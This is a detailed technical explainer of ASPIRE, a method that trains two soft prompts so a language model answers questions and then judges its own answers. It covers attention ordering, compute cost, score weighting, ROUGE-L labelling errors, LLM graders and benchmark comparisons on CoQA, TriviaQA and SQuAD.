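For the vitamin question, the model processes "Vitamin K" followed by the second prompt, with "correct" as the target, and "Vitamin C" followed by the same prompt, with "wrong" as the target. If the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 for "Vitamin C", the loss for that answer is 0.69, and if it gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The model assigns probabilities across its whole vocabulary, so training also makes words other than "correct" and "wrong" less likely at this position.

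The loss averages the right answers and the wrong answers separately, so the two groups have equal weight even when there are nine wrong answers for every right one. A judge that always favoured "wrong" would therefore gain nothing. The weighting can hurt calibration, though, because it trains the judge as if half of all answers were right. OPT-2.7B with the first prompt is right on 80.5% of CoQA questions and 29.2% of TriviaQA questions, so the judge's output, read as a probability of being right, may be too low on CoQA and too high on TriviaQA. ASPIRE is mainly meant for ranking answers, and Chen and colleagues keep the version of the second prompt with the highest AUROC on a held-out 20% of the training data.

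When the model answers a new question, the learned judgement, P(correct), is calculated from the probabilities of "correct" and "wrong" with the same formula as the score for the written prompt "The answer is". The only difference is that 50 learned vectors replace those three words. If both prompts follow the same answer from the same model, and the first prompt is in place in both cases, any difference in AUROC between the two judgements must come from the training.

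### Why the second prompt cannot change the answer

In the joined input, the parts stand in this order:

[first prompt; question; answer; second prompt]

OPT and GPT-2 are transformers in which each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. They do this through attention. Every position has a query, a key and a value, which are vectors computed from its current state. The query at position i is compared with the keys of the positions it can attend to, and the results become weights for adding up their values. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) writes out the sum for a model with learned vectors at the front. It starts at the first of these vectors and stops at position i:

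zᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ, for all j up to and including i

Here vⱼ is the value at position j, and the weights aᵢⱼ sum to 1. In the first layer, then, positions after i cannot affect the result at position i. The second layer computes each position's result from the first-layer results at that position and earlier ones, so later positions cannot affect it either. The same is true through all 32 layers of OPT-2.7B.

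The second prompt comes after the last token of the answer, so adding it does not change the states of the question or the answer. The model can therefore reuse the keys and values it stored for those tokens while generating the answer, and process only the new part of the input. Training the second prompt cannot change the answers either, because generation depends only on the model and the first prompt, and Chen and Yoon keep both fixed during that stage.

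A judging prompt placed before the question would change every later state, so the model would have to process the question and answer again. Adapters, which change a network's internal computation, can also require this reprocessing if they are switched on only for judging. The earlier states also couldn't be reused in T5's encoder, because its positions attend in both directions.

The two prompts have different roles because of their positions. Nothing precedes the first prompt, so its internal states are the same for every question, and it influences the answer only because later tokens attend to it. The second prompt can attend to the question and the answer, so its states differ from one answer to the next. The state at its last position must contain enough information for the model to choose between "correct" and "wrong".

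The second prompt might not use this access. *All You Need is One* (2025) studied another form of prompt tuning in a T5-Base model and found that the soft prompts attended mostly to one another and only slightly to the input. That method replaced the prompt vectors at every layer, discarding any information the old ones had gathered. ASPIRE adds vectors only at the input, so they can carry information from one layer to the next. ASPIRE's loss also penalizes a judge that ignores the answer. Such a judge would give the right and wrong answers to a question the same probabilities, so its loss, averaged equally over the two groups, could not fall below 0.69.

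Only the first prompt is independent of the other. The second learns from states that the first has helped to shape and from answers generated with it, so it would probably need retraining if a developer replaced the first. To keep the original model's answers, a developer would have to leave out the first prompt and train the judging prompt on those answers instead.

### Size and running cost

Each prompt in ASPIRE has 50 vectors. For OPT-2.7B, each vector contains 2,560 numbers, so each prompt has 128,000 learned numbers and the two together have 256,000, or about 0.01% of the model's parameters. The share shrinks as models grow, because the number of parameters rises much faster than the width of the embeddings. The largest OPT model has 175 billion parameters and embeddings of 12,288 numbers (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022, *OPT*), so two prompts for it would contain 1.2 million numbers,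 or 0.0007% of the total.

Training only the prompt doesn't reduce computation in proportion to the number of trained parameters, because every step still runs forward through the entire model and backward to the prompt. Chen and colleagues trained on 40-gigabyte GPUs and left out examples longer than 700 tokens to save memory. Each step for the second prompt uses one right answer and two wrong ones, so it takes about three times as much computation as a step for the first. The developer also needs access to the model's embeddings and gradients, which a service that only accepts and returns text does not provide.

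Chen and colleagues measure the computation needed at answering time in passes through the model. Generating an answer takes one pass to process the question and up to one more for each token of the answer. The second prompt adds one pass, as does a short written question. Methods that sample more answers must generate each one token by token. The table shows how many passes each method adds to generating the original answer, for answers of five and 100 tokens. It leaves out the work of scoring the samples for the entropy methods.

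| Method | Extra answers | Extra passes, 5 tokens | Extra passes, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written question, "The answer is" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ASPIRE's second prompt | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| P(True) with four sampled answers | 4 | 25 | 405 |
| Predictive or semantic entropy with ten sampled answers | 10 | 60 | 1,010 |

Pass counts overstate the reduction in computation for short answers. The single pass for the second prompt processes 50 vectors, as many positions as ten samples of five tokens each, so the amount of arithmetic is similar. The single pass is faster because a GPU can process the 50 vectors together, whereas it must generate the tokens of a sample one after another. Running the ten samples in parallel would reduce this difference in time. With answers of 100 tokens, ASPIRE clearly needs less arithmetic and less time, since the ten samples contain 1,000 tokens and the second prompt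 still has 50 vectors.

ASPIRE is therefore preferable to sampling in that it uses less compute, but it has no such advantage over asking the model a written question after it answers. Training is preferable to asking that question only if it leads the model to judge its answers better.

### Combining likelihood with judgement

ASPIRE does not rank answers by the learned judgement alone. Its selection score for a question x adds the logarithms of two numbers:

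g(x) = (1 − a) × log(normalised likelihood) + a × log P(correct)

The normalised likelihood measures how likely the model was to generate the answer with the first prompt. P(correct) is the judgement the model gives with the second prompt. The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues tried five values on TriviaQA questions set aside for the purpose, chose 0.25 because it worked best, and used it for all their models and datasets.

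Suppose one answer has a normalised likelihood of 0.60 and a judgement of 0.20, while another has 0.45 and 0.95:

first answer: 0.75 × log 0.60 + 0.25 × log 0.20 = −0.383 − 0.402 = −0.79

second answer: 0.75 × log 0.45 + 0.25 × log 0.95 = −0.599 − 0.013 = −0.61

Likelihood alone would rank the first answer higher, but the judgement reverses the order. With a threshold of −0.7, the system would give the second answer and withhold the first.

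The judgements must differ a lot to reverse the ranking, because the likelihood has three times the weight. If one answer is r times as likely as another, the less likely answer needs a judgement more than r³ times as high to rank above it. Here r is 0.60 ÷ 0.45, or 1.33, and r³ is 2.37, so the second answer would rank first with any judgement above 0.47.

The logarithm also makes a low judgement affect the score more than a high one. Raising the judgement from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.17 to the score, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 subtracts 0.98. A very low judgement can therefore pull down the score of a likely answer, but a high one can do little to raise the score of an unlikely answer.

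The score is never above zero, so e raised to the score is between 0 and 1. For the two answers above, this gives 0.46 and 0.54. These values are weighted geometric means of likelihood and judgement, so they need not match the share of answers that are right.

Chen and colleagues list scores for eight TriviaQA answers from OPT-2.7B with the first prompt. The table adds e raised to each score.

| Question | Model's answer | Label | Score | e^score |
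|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea joined to the Mediterranean by the Suez Canal | Red Sea | right | −0.23 | 0.79 |
| Country where Sun Yat-sen overthrew the emperor | China | right | −0.42 | 0.66 |
| Most successful UK solo artist in the USA | Elton John | right | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| Decade of Anne Bancroft's birth | 1930s | right | −0.90 | 0.41 |
| Director of the CIA, 1976–81 | George H W Bush | wrong | −1.04 | 0.35 |
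| Film boosted by the song "Gangsta's Paradise" | Scarface | wrong | −1.05 | 0.35 |
| Song that interrupted the run of "Bette Davis Eyes" at number one | Bette Davis Eyes | wrong | −2.28 | 0.10 |
| Gerald Ford's middle name | William | wrong | −2.82 | 0.06 |

A threshold of −1 separates the two groups perfectly, but Chen and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the method's advantages, so the examples don't show how often it succeeds. One label is also doubtful. The automatic comparison marked "George H W Bush" wrong on the CIA question because it has too many extra words, although it names the same man as the reference answer, "George Bush". If that label were corrected, the ranking would still be perfect, but a threshold of −1 would withhold a right answer.

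## The labelled answers used for training

An automatic comparison of words produced the label on "George H W Bush" and the labels that trained ASPIRE's second prompt. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 training questions from each dataset and generated ten answers per question, making about half a million answers per dataset, far too many to grade by hand. Grading errors affect the judge's training. They also affect its measured performance, because the same kind of comparison decides which test answers count as right.

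### From one question to a set of labelled answers

The reference answer to the vitamin question is "Vitamin K". Using the first prompt, the model runs a beam search and returns its ten highest-scoring answers. A program scores each answer's similarity to the reference from 0 to 1 and labels the answer correct if the score is above 0.9. If "Vitamin C" ranks first, "Vitamin K" ranks third, and the rest are other vitamins and a few stranger answers, only "Vitamin K" is labelled correct.

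The training set for this question has two parts. The correct part always contains the reference answer, plus up to two of the model's own passing answers, starting with the most probable. The wrong part contains up to ten failing answers, so all nine are included here. If all ten answers fail, the reference is the only correct example. If all ten pass, Chen and colleagues keep the two most probable and add a default wrong answer, such as an empty string, so that every question has at least one wrong example. This should seldom be necessary, because beam search returns ten different strings, which will rarely all match the reference closely enough to pass.

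### Why the wrong answers should be plausible

In use, the judge has to grade the model's top answer, which is usually plausible even when it is wrong. Training on random wrong answers would prepare the judge poorly for this. It could reject "bicycle" as an answer to the vitamin question just because it is off topic, and still accept a plausible wrong answer like "Vitamin C".

Easy examples also soon contribute little to training. If the judge gives the word "wrong" a probability p for a wrong answer, the gradient of the loss with respect to that word's logit is p − 1. The gradient's size is 0.01 if p is 0.99 for "bicycle", and 0.70 if p is 0.30 for "Vitamin C", so the plausible mistake produces a gradient 70 times as large at that logit.

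Chen and colleagues compared beam search with random sampling at three temperatures. The model divides every logit by the temperature before converting logits to probabilities. At a temperature of 2, a token that was 1,000 times less probable than another becomes only 32 times less probable, so odd answers are common. At 0.1, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes 1,024 times as probable, so the ten samples are mostly copies of one answer. The table gives the AUROC of ASPIRE's selection score after training on each kind of sample.

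| Training answers from | GPT2-XL: CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD | OPT-2.7B: CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 0.1 | 74.2% | 80.7% | 77.6% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 80.5% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 76.2% | 81.4% | 78.7% | 79.9% | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 73.0% | 80.1% | 77.0% | 77.9% | 82.4% | 80.4% |
| Beam search | 78.3% | 83.2% | 78.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% | 82.6% |

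A temperature of 2 gave the lowest AUROC in every column. On CoQA, GPT2-XL's likelihood alone scores 72.8%. A judge trained on the odd answers sampled at this temperature adds only 0.2 points to that, while one trained on beam-search answers adds 5.5. The low temperature was nearly as bad in most columns, probably because ten copies of one answer give the judge little to compare. Beam search and a temperature of 1 gave similar results except with GPT2-XL on CoQA and TriviaQA, and Chen and colleagues conclude that either works.

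### Grading by shared words

ROUGE-L, the similarity score in ASPIRE, comes from research on automatic summarization. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the number of words in the answer, and recall is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The usual form of ROUGE-L, called F1, combines the two:

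ROUGE-L = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in answer + words in reference)

"George H W Bush" has four words, the reference "George Bush" has two, and they share two. The score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. For testing, Chen and colleagues count an answer as right if it scores above 0.7, so this answer just fails. The next table applies the formula to possible answers to the vitamin question, of which only the last two are actually wrong.

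| Answer | Shared words | ROUGE-L | Cut-off 0.9 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin K | 2 | 1.00 | right | right | right |
| Probably vitamin K | 2 | 0.80 | wrong | right | right |
| It is vitamin K | 2 | 0.67 | wrong | wrong | right |
| K | 1 | 0.67 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Vitamin C | 1 | 0.50 | wrong | wrong | right |
| Calcium | 0 | 0.00 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

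Any cut-off on this score that accepts "K" and "It is vitamin K" also accepts "Probably vitamin K", which does no harm. But lowering the cut-off to accept longer phrasings soon lets in the wrong answer "Vitamin C". The training cut-off of 0.9 is very strict. One extra word makes a right answer fail unless the reference has at least five words. An answer that replaces one word of the reference with a wrong one passes only if the reference has at least eleven words.

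Chen and colleagues checked the training cut-off by grading ten OPT-2.7B answers to each of 50 training questions per dataset, 1,500 answers in all. No wrong answer scored above 0.9. To choose the cut-off for testing, they graded another 200 answers per dataset, leaving out any that scored exactly 0 or 1 because they regarded these as almost certainly wrong or right. They report precision and recall, from which the counts in the table are calculated. Of the 200 answers for each dataset, 160 were wrong on CoQA, 160 on TriviaQA and 139 on SQuAD.

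| Cut-off | CoQA: wrong answers accepted | CoQA: right answers rejected | TriviaQA: accepted | TriviaQA: rejected | SQuAD: accepted | SQuAD: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 124 | 0 | 141 | 0 | 71 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 2 | 60 | 3 | 29 | 18 |
| 0.7 | 16 | 10 | 2 | 24 | 8 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 38 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

Chen and colleagues would rather reject some right answers than accept wrong ones, because they have safety-critical uses in mind. Of the nine cut-offs they tried, 0.7 is the lowest that catches at least 90% of the wrong answers on all three datasets. It also makes the fewest errors overall on CoQA and TriviaQA. It still mislabels 13% of the partly matching answers on those two datasets and about a quarter of those on SQuAD.

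At a threshold of 0.9, nearly every right answer with a partial match counts as wrong. The judge's "correct" examples are therefore clean, but its "wrong" examples include right answers that are worded differently. The training data may contain more of these mislabelled answers than the hand-graded sample, because a beam search for ten different answers will often return several phrasings of the same one.

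### When the grader and the judge share a bias

Mislabelled answers do limited harm if the errors are random. Suppose the grader rejects a fixed share d of right answers, whatever their wording, and never accepts a wrong one. An answer with probability p of being right then has probability (1 − d) × p of being labelled "correct". A judge trained on these labels gives probabilities that are too low, but it still ranks answers correctly.

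The order can change when the share of right answers the grader rejects depends on their wording. Suppose the grader rejects 5% of short right answers and 60% of long ones. A long answer with a 90% chance of being right gets the label "correct" 36% of the time, while a short answer with a 50% chance gets it 47.5% of the time. The judge learns to rank the short answer higher, although it is less likely to be right. If the same grader labels the test answers, this ranking raises the judge's test score.

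Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed how this problem affects testing. They proved that grading errors unrelated to a confidence score add noise to its AUROC and can pull it toward 50%, but don't favour any method over another. Errors that correlate with the score can systematically raise or lower its AUROC. Their experiments covered eight confidence scores, seven graders, four models and four datasets, and the ranking of the scores changed with the grader. Answer length, used as a confidence score, did fairly well when graders compared words or embeddings, but came last when a language model did the grading. The rankings of likelihood, perplexity and probes (small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations) also changed sharply.

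*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels from ROUGE-L, at a cut-off of 0.3, with labels from GPT-4o mini for answers by Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, one of ASPIRE's datasets. On Mistral's answers, perplexity has an AUROC of 84.3% with the ROUGE-L labels, and semantic entropy has 72.6%. With GPT-4o mini's labels, perplexity's AUROC falls to 62.7%, below semantic entropy's 70.7%. On Llama's answers, the same change of labels instead raises perplexity's AUROC from 73.3% to 78.9%. ROUGE-L labels can therefore raise or lower a score's AUROC, so a developer can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount.

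Some of this distortion should be smaller in ASPIRE. The same paper reports that adding five worked examples, which show the model the expected answer format, closed the gap between the two graders for perplexity on Llama but left a gap of 16 points on Mistral. ASPIRE's first prompt has a similar effect on format. Its cut-off is also stricter than the 0.3 that would accept "Vitamin C".

Chen and colleagues repeated their tests with cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.9, and ASPIRE's AUROC on OPT-2.7B stayed within 0.6 points of its value at 0.7. The exact cut-off therefore matters little within this range, but ROUGE-L penalizes extra words at all three. ASPIRE's judge is trained on ROUGE-L labels and semantic entropy is not, so the comparison between them may favour ASPIRE. Measuring AUROC on human labels would help show whether it does, but Chen and colleagues used their hand-graded answers only to choose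 the cut-offs.

### Grading with a language model

Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers and found that grades from language models matched theirs most closely. The next closest match came from ROUGE-L recall, requiring an answer to contain every word of the reference in order. This rule accepts "George H W Bush" and "It is vitamin K". It would also accept "Vitamin C or vitamin K", so a model could pass by listing several guesses.

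A language model can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but its labels depend heavily on its instructions. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish between checking whether the reference supports everything in the answer and checking whether the answer is factually correct. The answer "George H W Bush" is factually correct, but a grader checking for support would reject it if it treated the initials, which the reference lacks, as an unsupported claim.

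Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person graded them all for factual correctness, and a second graded 300 as a check. The table compares automatic graders with the first person's labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The two people's labels had a kappa of 0.81.

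| Grader | Llama's answers | Gemma's answers | Mistral's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, cut-off fitted to human labels | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about support in the reference | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, asked about factual correctness | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about support | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, asked about factual correctness | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
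| Llama 3 8B, asked about factual correctness | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

With the wrong instructions, GPT-5.4 was a worse grader than ROUGE-L. It rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 right answers, but 40 after the instructions were changed. Valjakka and colleagues separately varied the length of the instructions, their structure and what they told another grader, GPT-5 mini, to look for. Only the last made a clear difference. Even with good instructions, Llama 3 8B accepted most of the wrong answers it graded from Llama and Mistral.

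The ROUGE-L row doesn't give an error rate for ASPIRE, because the answers in this test were longer and the best cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the 0.7 and 0.9 used in ASPIRE. A cut-off that works for two-word answers can be useless for whole sentences, so a developer who copies ASPIRE's values would first need to make sure the model answers as briefly as the references do.

Refusals need their own label, because a grader may otherwise treat "I don't know" as a false claim. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting false answers, uses a language model to label answers as correct, hallucinated or abstaining, then reduces the labels to two. The grading model should also differ from the model under test. Santilli and colleagues warn that if a model grades its own answers, its grading errors may correlate with its confidence and inflate the results.

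Labelling ASPIRE's half a million answers with a language model would cost much more than using ROUGE-L. A developer could reduce the cost by automatically accepting exact matches and using the language model only for the remaining answers, with people checking a small set.

### How many questions are enough

ASPIRE's labels take little work to produce once each question has a reference answer, but someone has to write the questions and references. Chen and colleagues trained OPT-2.7B's two prompts on 1,000 to 50,000 questions. They conclude that ASPIRE trained on 2,000 questions outperforms the scores available without any training "by a large margin". The table shows those scores in its first two rows and ASPIRE's results in the rest.

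| Method and training questions | CoQA: AUACC | CoQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: AUACC | TriviaQA: AUROC | SQuAD: AUACC | SQuAD: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, none | 75.3% | 69.2% | 41.2% | 78.9% | 47.2% | 62.9% |
| Semantic entropy, none | 76.3% | 71.0% | 40.7% | 78.1% | 51.5% | 68.4% |
| ASPIRE, 1,000 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 45.7% | 79.0% | 85.4% | 71.4% |
| ASPIRE, 2,000 | 85.7% | 73.7% | 46.6% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 75.7% |
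| ASPIRE, 5,000 | 87.8% | 74.6% | 49.8% | 82.1% | 90.1% | 77.1% |
| ASPIRE, 10,000 | 90.5% | 78.3% | 51.9% | 83.1% | 92.5% | 79.5% |
| ASPIRE, 50,000 | 92.6% | 80.3% | 55.1% | 84.4% | 94.7% | 82.6% |

ASPIRE's lead over the entropy scores is larger in AUACC than in AUROC. With 2,000 questions, its AUACC is 9.4 points above the better entropy score on CoQA, 5.4 on TriviaQA and 36.7 on SQuAD, while the gains in AUROC are 2.8, 0.3 and 7.3 points. AUACC also rises when the answers improve, and ASPIRE's answers come from a model with the first prompt, which answers better and more briefly than the original model used for the entropy scores. With 1,000 questions, ASPIRE's AUROC on CoQA is four points below that of semantic entropy on the untrained model, even though its AUACC is higher.

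So 2,000 questions are enough to build a better answering system, but there is only weak evidence that they are enough to train a good judge. A fair test would train the first prompt on those 2,000 questions, then compare ASPIRE with likelihood or entropy on that prompt's answers. Chen and colleagues make this comparison only with 50,000 questions. With that many, semantic entropy has an AUROC of 74.6% on CoQA, 81.6% on TriviaQA and 76.5% on SQuAD. These are all higher than ASPIRE's results with 2,000, but the comparison is unfair to ASPIRE because the first prompt behind the entropy scores was trained on 25 times as many questions.

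The training schedule may also make small datasets look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues used 50,000 training steps for every dataset size. With eight questions per step and a fifth of the data held out, training makes ten passes through the largest dataset but 500 through the smallest. A soft prompt could overfit the smallest dataset's 800 training questions long before training ends, although choosing the version that performs best on held-out questions limits the effect.

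The experiment also doesn't show how much data each prompt needs, because both had less data at the smaller sizes. Keeping a well-trained first prompt and reducing only the labelled answers for the second would show how many a judge needs. It could need far fewer than 50,000 questions, because a thousand graded examples were enough in later work with LoRA adapters, which add small trained matrices to a model's fixed weights.

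### Reference answers and reused questions

ASPIRE's training data includes reference answers as correct examples, although the model did not write them. When all ten generated answers to a question are wrong, the judge could learn to separate right answers from wrong ones by style alone, for instance if the references are shorter or use different punctuation. This cue no longer helps after training, when the model writes every answer. The references could also be useful. They provide right answers to questions the model gets wrong, and those with a low likelihood train the judge not to rely on likelihood alone.

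Chen and colleagues did not train a judge without the references, so their results don't show which effect is larger. The nearest evidence is in *Mind the Generation Process* (2025), in which Han, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models to state their confidence at any point in an answer. To label a question or an unfinished answer, they had a model complete it 30 times and used the share of correct answers as the label. They labelled a finished answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They then trained one model on data built with another.

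Exchanging data between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 made little difference to calibration. Exchanging it between Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, which come from different developers, made little difference on commonsense questions but clearly harmed calibration on GSM8K maths problems. Han and colleagues suggest that the two models' accuracy on GSM8K differed too much for the labels to transfer. That explanation concerns how often each model is right, not how it words its answers. The references added in ASPIRE are right whoever wrote them, so this result is only a weak reason to worry about them.

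Both prompts are also trained on the same questions. If the first prompt has memorized some of the reference answers, the model will make fewer mistakes on these questions than on new ones, and its right answers will look unusually certain. The judge would then be trained on a different mix of answers from the one it will have to grade.

The first prompt should memorize little of the full dataset, because it has 128,000 learned numbers for 40,000 questions, or about three per question. With 800 questions, it has 160 per question and is trained on each one hundreds of times, so reusing those questions to generate labelled answers may partly explain ASPIRE's low AUROC at the smallest size. A developer could avoid this problem by training the first prompt on half the questions and generating labelled answers to the other half, but Chen and colleagues did not test such a split. Their test questions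 were new to both prompts, so any harm from reused questions or added references has already lowered their reported AUROC, whereas a bias shared with ROUGE-L could have raised it.

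## Learned judgement against prompting on the same answers

To test whether training a judging prompt is worthwhile, Chen and colleagues had each model answer the test questions once and then ranked those answers by several scores. Because the answers and their accuracy stay fixed, any difference in AUACC or AUROC comes from the scores.

### The main experiment

The test sets contain 7,983 questions from CoQA, 8,000 from TriviaQA and 5,928 from SQuAD. For TriviaQA, each question comes after five other trivia questions with their answers. Chen and colleagues trained prompts for three OPT models (350 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters) and three GPT-2 models (Medium, Large and XL), using 50,000 training questions per dataset.

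The table shows the results for OPT-2.7B with the first prompt, which was trained to improve its answers. The written question is "The answer is", and P(True) includes four sampled answers. "Learned judgement alone" is ASPIRE's selection score with the weight a set to 1, which leaves out likelihood.

| Score | CoQA: AUROC | CoQA: AUACC | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: AUACC | SQuAD: AUROC | SQuAD: AUACC |
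|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written question | 50.8% | 81.3% | 56.0% | 33.0% | 57.0% | 86.3% |
| P(True) | 51.0% | 81.1% | 56.3% | 33.5% | 49.5% | 82.6% |
| Learned judgement alone | 76.1% | 91.3% | 76.4% | 48.8% | 79.5% | 93.8% |
| Likelihood | 74.2% | 90.8% | 81.7% | 53.6% | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Predictive entropy | 72.9% | 90.6% | 82.2% | 53.9% | 75.6% | 93.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 74.6% | 91.2% | 81.6% | 53.6% | 76.5% | 93.2% |
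| ASPIRE (likelihood and judgement) | 80.3% | 92.6% | 84.4% | 55.1% | 82.6% | 94.7% |

The first and third rows compare prompting with training most directly, because they differ only in the text or vectors after the answer. Training raises AUROC by 25 points on CoQA, 20 on TriviaQA and 22 on SQuAD.

The other five models show the same pattern. Across all 18 combinations of model and dataset, the learned judgement alone has an AUROC of at least 62.5% (OPT-350M on CoQA), while neither form of prompting exceeds 60.8% (P(True) with GPT2-Medium on TriviaQA).

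The first prompt might put the written question at a disadvantage, because it makes the model give short answers and is still in place when the model is given the question. Without the first prompt, the written question has an AUROC of 52.3% on CoQA, 59.0% on TriviaQA and 59.1% on SQuAD. These figures are one to three points higher than with the prompt, though the model's answers are also different without it. Any interference is therefore probably too small to explain a gap of 20 points or more.

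### Likelihood is the stronger baseline

Prompted judgement scores close to chance, so beating it is a weak test. Ranking OPT-2.7B's answers by likelihood needs no judging prompt, and it does better than the learned judgement on TriviaQA (81.7% against 76.4%) but worse on CoQA, by 1.9 points, and on SQuAD, by 3.8.

OPT-2.7B is also the model on which the learned judgement compares best with likelihood. Across all six models, the judgement alone ranks answers better than likelihood does in only four of 18 cases. With GPT2-XL, it does worse on every dataset, by five to ten points.

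Combining the judgement with likelihood does better than either alone in all 18 cases. For OPT-2.7B on TriviaQA, adding the weaker score to the stronger one raises AUROC from 81.7% to 84.4%. The gains imply that the judgement contains information that likelihood does not, though some of it may only reflect the automatic grader's preference for certain wordings.

The exact weight matters little. Changing it from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers OPT-2.7B's AUROC by less than half a point on each dataset. A weight of 0.25 gives the highest AUACC in all 18 cases, although 0.5 gives a slightly higher AUROC in five of them, four of which are on TriviaQA.

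Larger OPT models judged their answers better. On CoQA, the judgement alone has an AUROC of 62.5% with 350 million parameters, 73.5% with 1.3 billion and 76.1% with 2.7 billion. The GPT-2 models show no such trend, and GPT2-XL, the largest of the three, has the lowest AUROC on all three datasets. Chen and colleagues expect similar improvements from ASPIRE on models of any size, but only the OPT results give that some support.

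The size of ASPIRE's improvement depends on the baseline. In their summary, Chen and Yoon report that ASPIRE raises AUROC on CoQA "from 51.3% to 80.3%". The 51.3% matches P(True) on the untrained OPT-30B, a different model with different answers. The paper's abstract uses a baseline of 74.6%, the AUROC of semantic entropy on the same answers from OPT-2.7B. Compared with the best untrained score on the same answers, ASPIRE gains 5.6 points on CoQA, 2.3 on TriviaQA and 6.1 on SQuAD.

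### How much each prompt contributes

ASPIRE's two prompts improve the system in different ways, so the total gain over an untrained model is a poor measure of the judge. The table starts with OPT-2.7B with its answers ranked by likelihood, then adds the first prompt, then the second.

| Dataset and measure | No prompts, likelihood | First prompt, likelihood | Both prompts, ASPIRE score |
|---|---|---|---|
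| CoQA: AUACC | 75.3% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| CoQA: AUROC | 70.2% | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| TriviaQA: AUACC | 40.9% | 53.6% | 55.1% |
| TriviaQA: AUROC | 78.9% | 81.7% | 84.4% |
| SQuAD: AUACC | 40.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% |
| SQuAD: AUROC | 57.2% | 75.7% | 82.6% |

The first prompt accounts for about 89% of the rise in AUACC on CoQA and TriviaQA, and for 97% on SQuAD. Most of this gain comes from better answers, but the first prompt also makes likelihood a better guide to correctness, most of all on SQuAD. The second prompt adds 1.5 to 1.9 points of AUACC on each dataset.

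Those small additions look more substantial beside the room that was left. Even a perfect ranking can't reach an AUACC of 100% if some answers are wrong. If a share A of the answers is right, a perfect ranking has an accuracy of 100% up to a coverage of A, and after that its accuracy at coverage c is A ÷ c. The area under that curve is

highest possible AUACC = A × (1 − ln A)

With the first prompt in place, this is 98.0% on CoQA, 65.2% on TriviaQA and 98.5% on SQuAD. The second prompt closes about a quarter of the 7.2-point gap that likelihood leaves on CoQA, an eighth of the gap on TriviaQA and a third on SQuAD.

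Chen and colleagues also compared ASPIRE with self-consistency, without holding the answers fixed. Self-consistency samples several answers, gives the most frequent one and uses its frequency as the selection score. With ten samples per question on OPT-2.7B and the first prompt, its AUACC was 90.6% on CoQA, 52.2% on TriviaQA and 92.3% on SQuAD, two to three points below ASPIRE on each. They note that self-consistency produces only ten different scores and that their way of computing the area favours such coarse scores, so the true difference may be larger.

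Part of ASPIRE's lead comes from its answers. On TriviaQA, the answers that it takes from beam search are right 29.2% of the time, and the most frequent samples are right 27.6% of the time. To separate the ranking from the answers, one can measure how far a score moves AUACC from the level of a random ranking, which equals the accuracy of the answers, towards the highest possible level:

share of possible gain = (AUACC − A) ÷ (A × (1 − ln A) − A)

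Self-consistency achieves 58% of the possible gain on CoQA, 69% on TriviaQA and 60% on SQuAD, while ASPIRE achieves 70%, 72% and 75%. ASPIRE's ranking is clearly better where the model has a passage to read. On TriviaQA the two methods rank about equally well, and most of ASPIRE's lead there comes from its more accurate answers.

### Scores below 50%

Some of the prompted scores rank answers worse than chance. With GPT2-XL and the first prompt, P(True) has an AUROC of 40.6% on TriviaQA. Its AUACC is 13.6%, while picking answers at random would give about 17.5%, the share of answers that are right.

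A score that has nothing to do with correctness also falls below 50% about half the time, by luck. With m right and n wrong answers and no ties, the standard deviation of its AUROC is

√((m + n + 1) ÷ (12 × m × n))

GPT2-XL gave about 1,396 right and 6,604 wrong answers on TriviaQA. With those counts, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of 0.9 points. An AUROC of 40.6% is 11 standard deviations below 50%, so P(True) does carry information about these answers, but it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The 49.5% for OPT-2.7B on SQuAD is only half a standard deviation below 50%, which is no evidence of a difference from chance.

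Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 40.6% into 59.4%, because it puts every wrongly ordered pair in the right order. If the wrong answer, "Vitamin C", has a P(True) of 0.6 and the right answer, "Vitamin K", has 0.4, subtracting both from 1 ranks "Vitamin K" first. But 59.4% is still below the 70.1% of the learned judgement alone on the same answers, and the 79.9% of likelihood.

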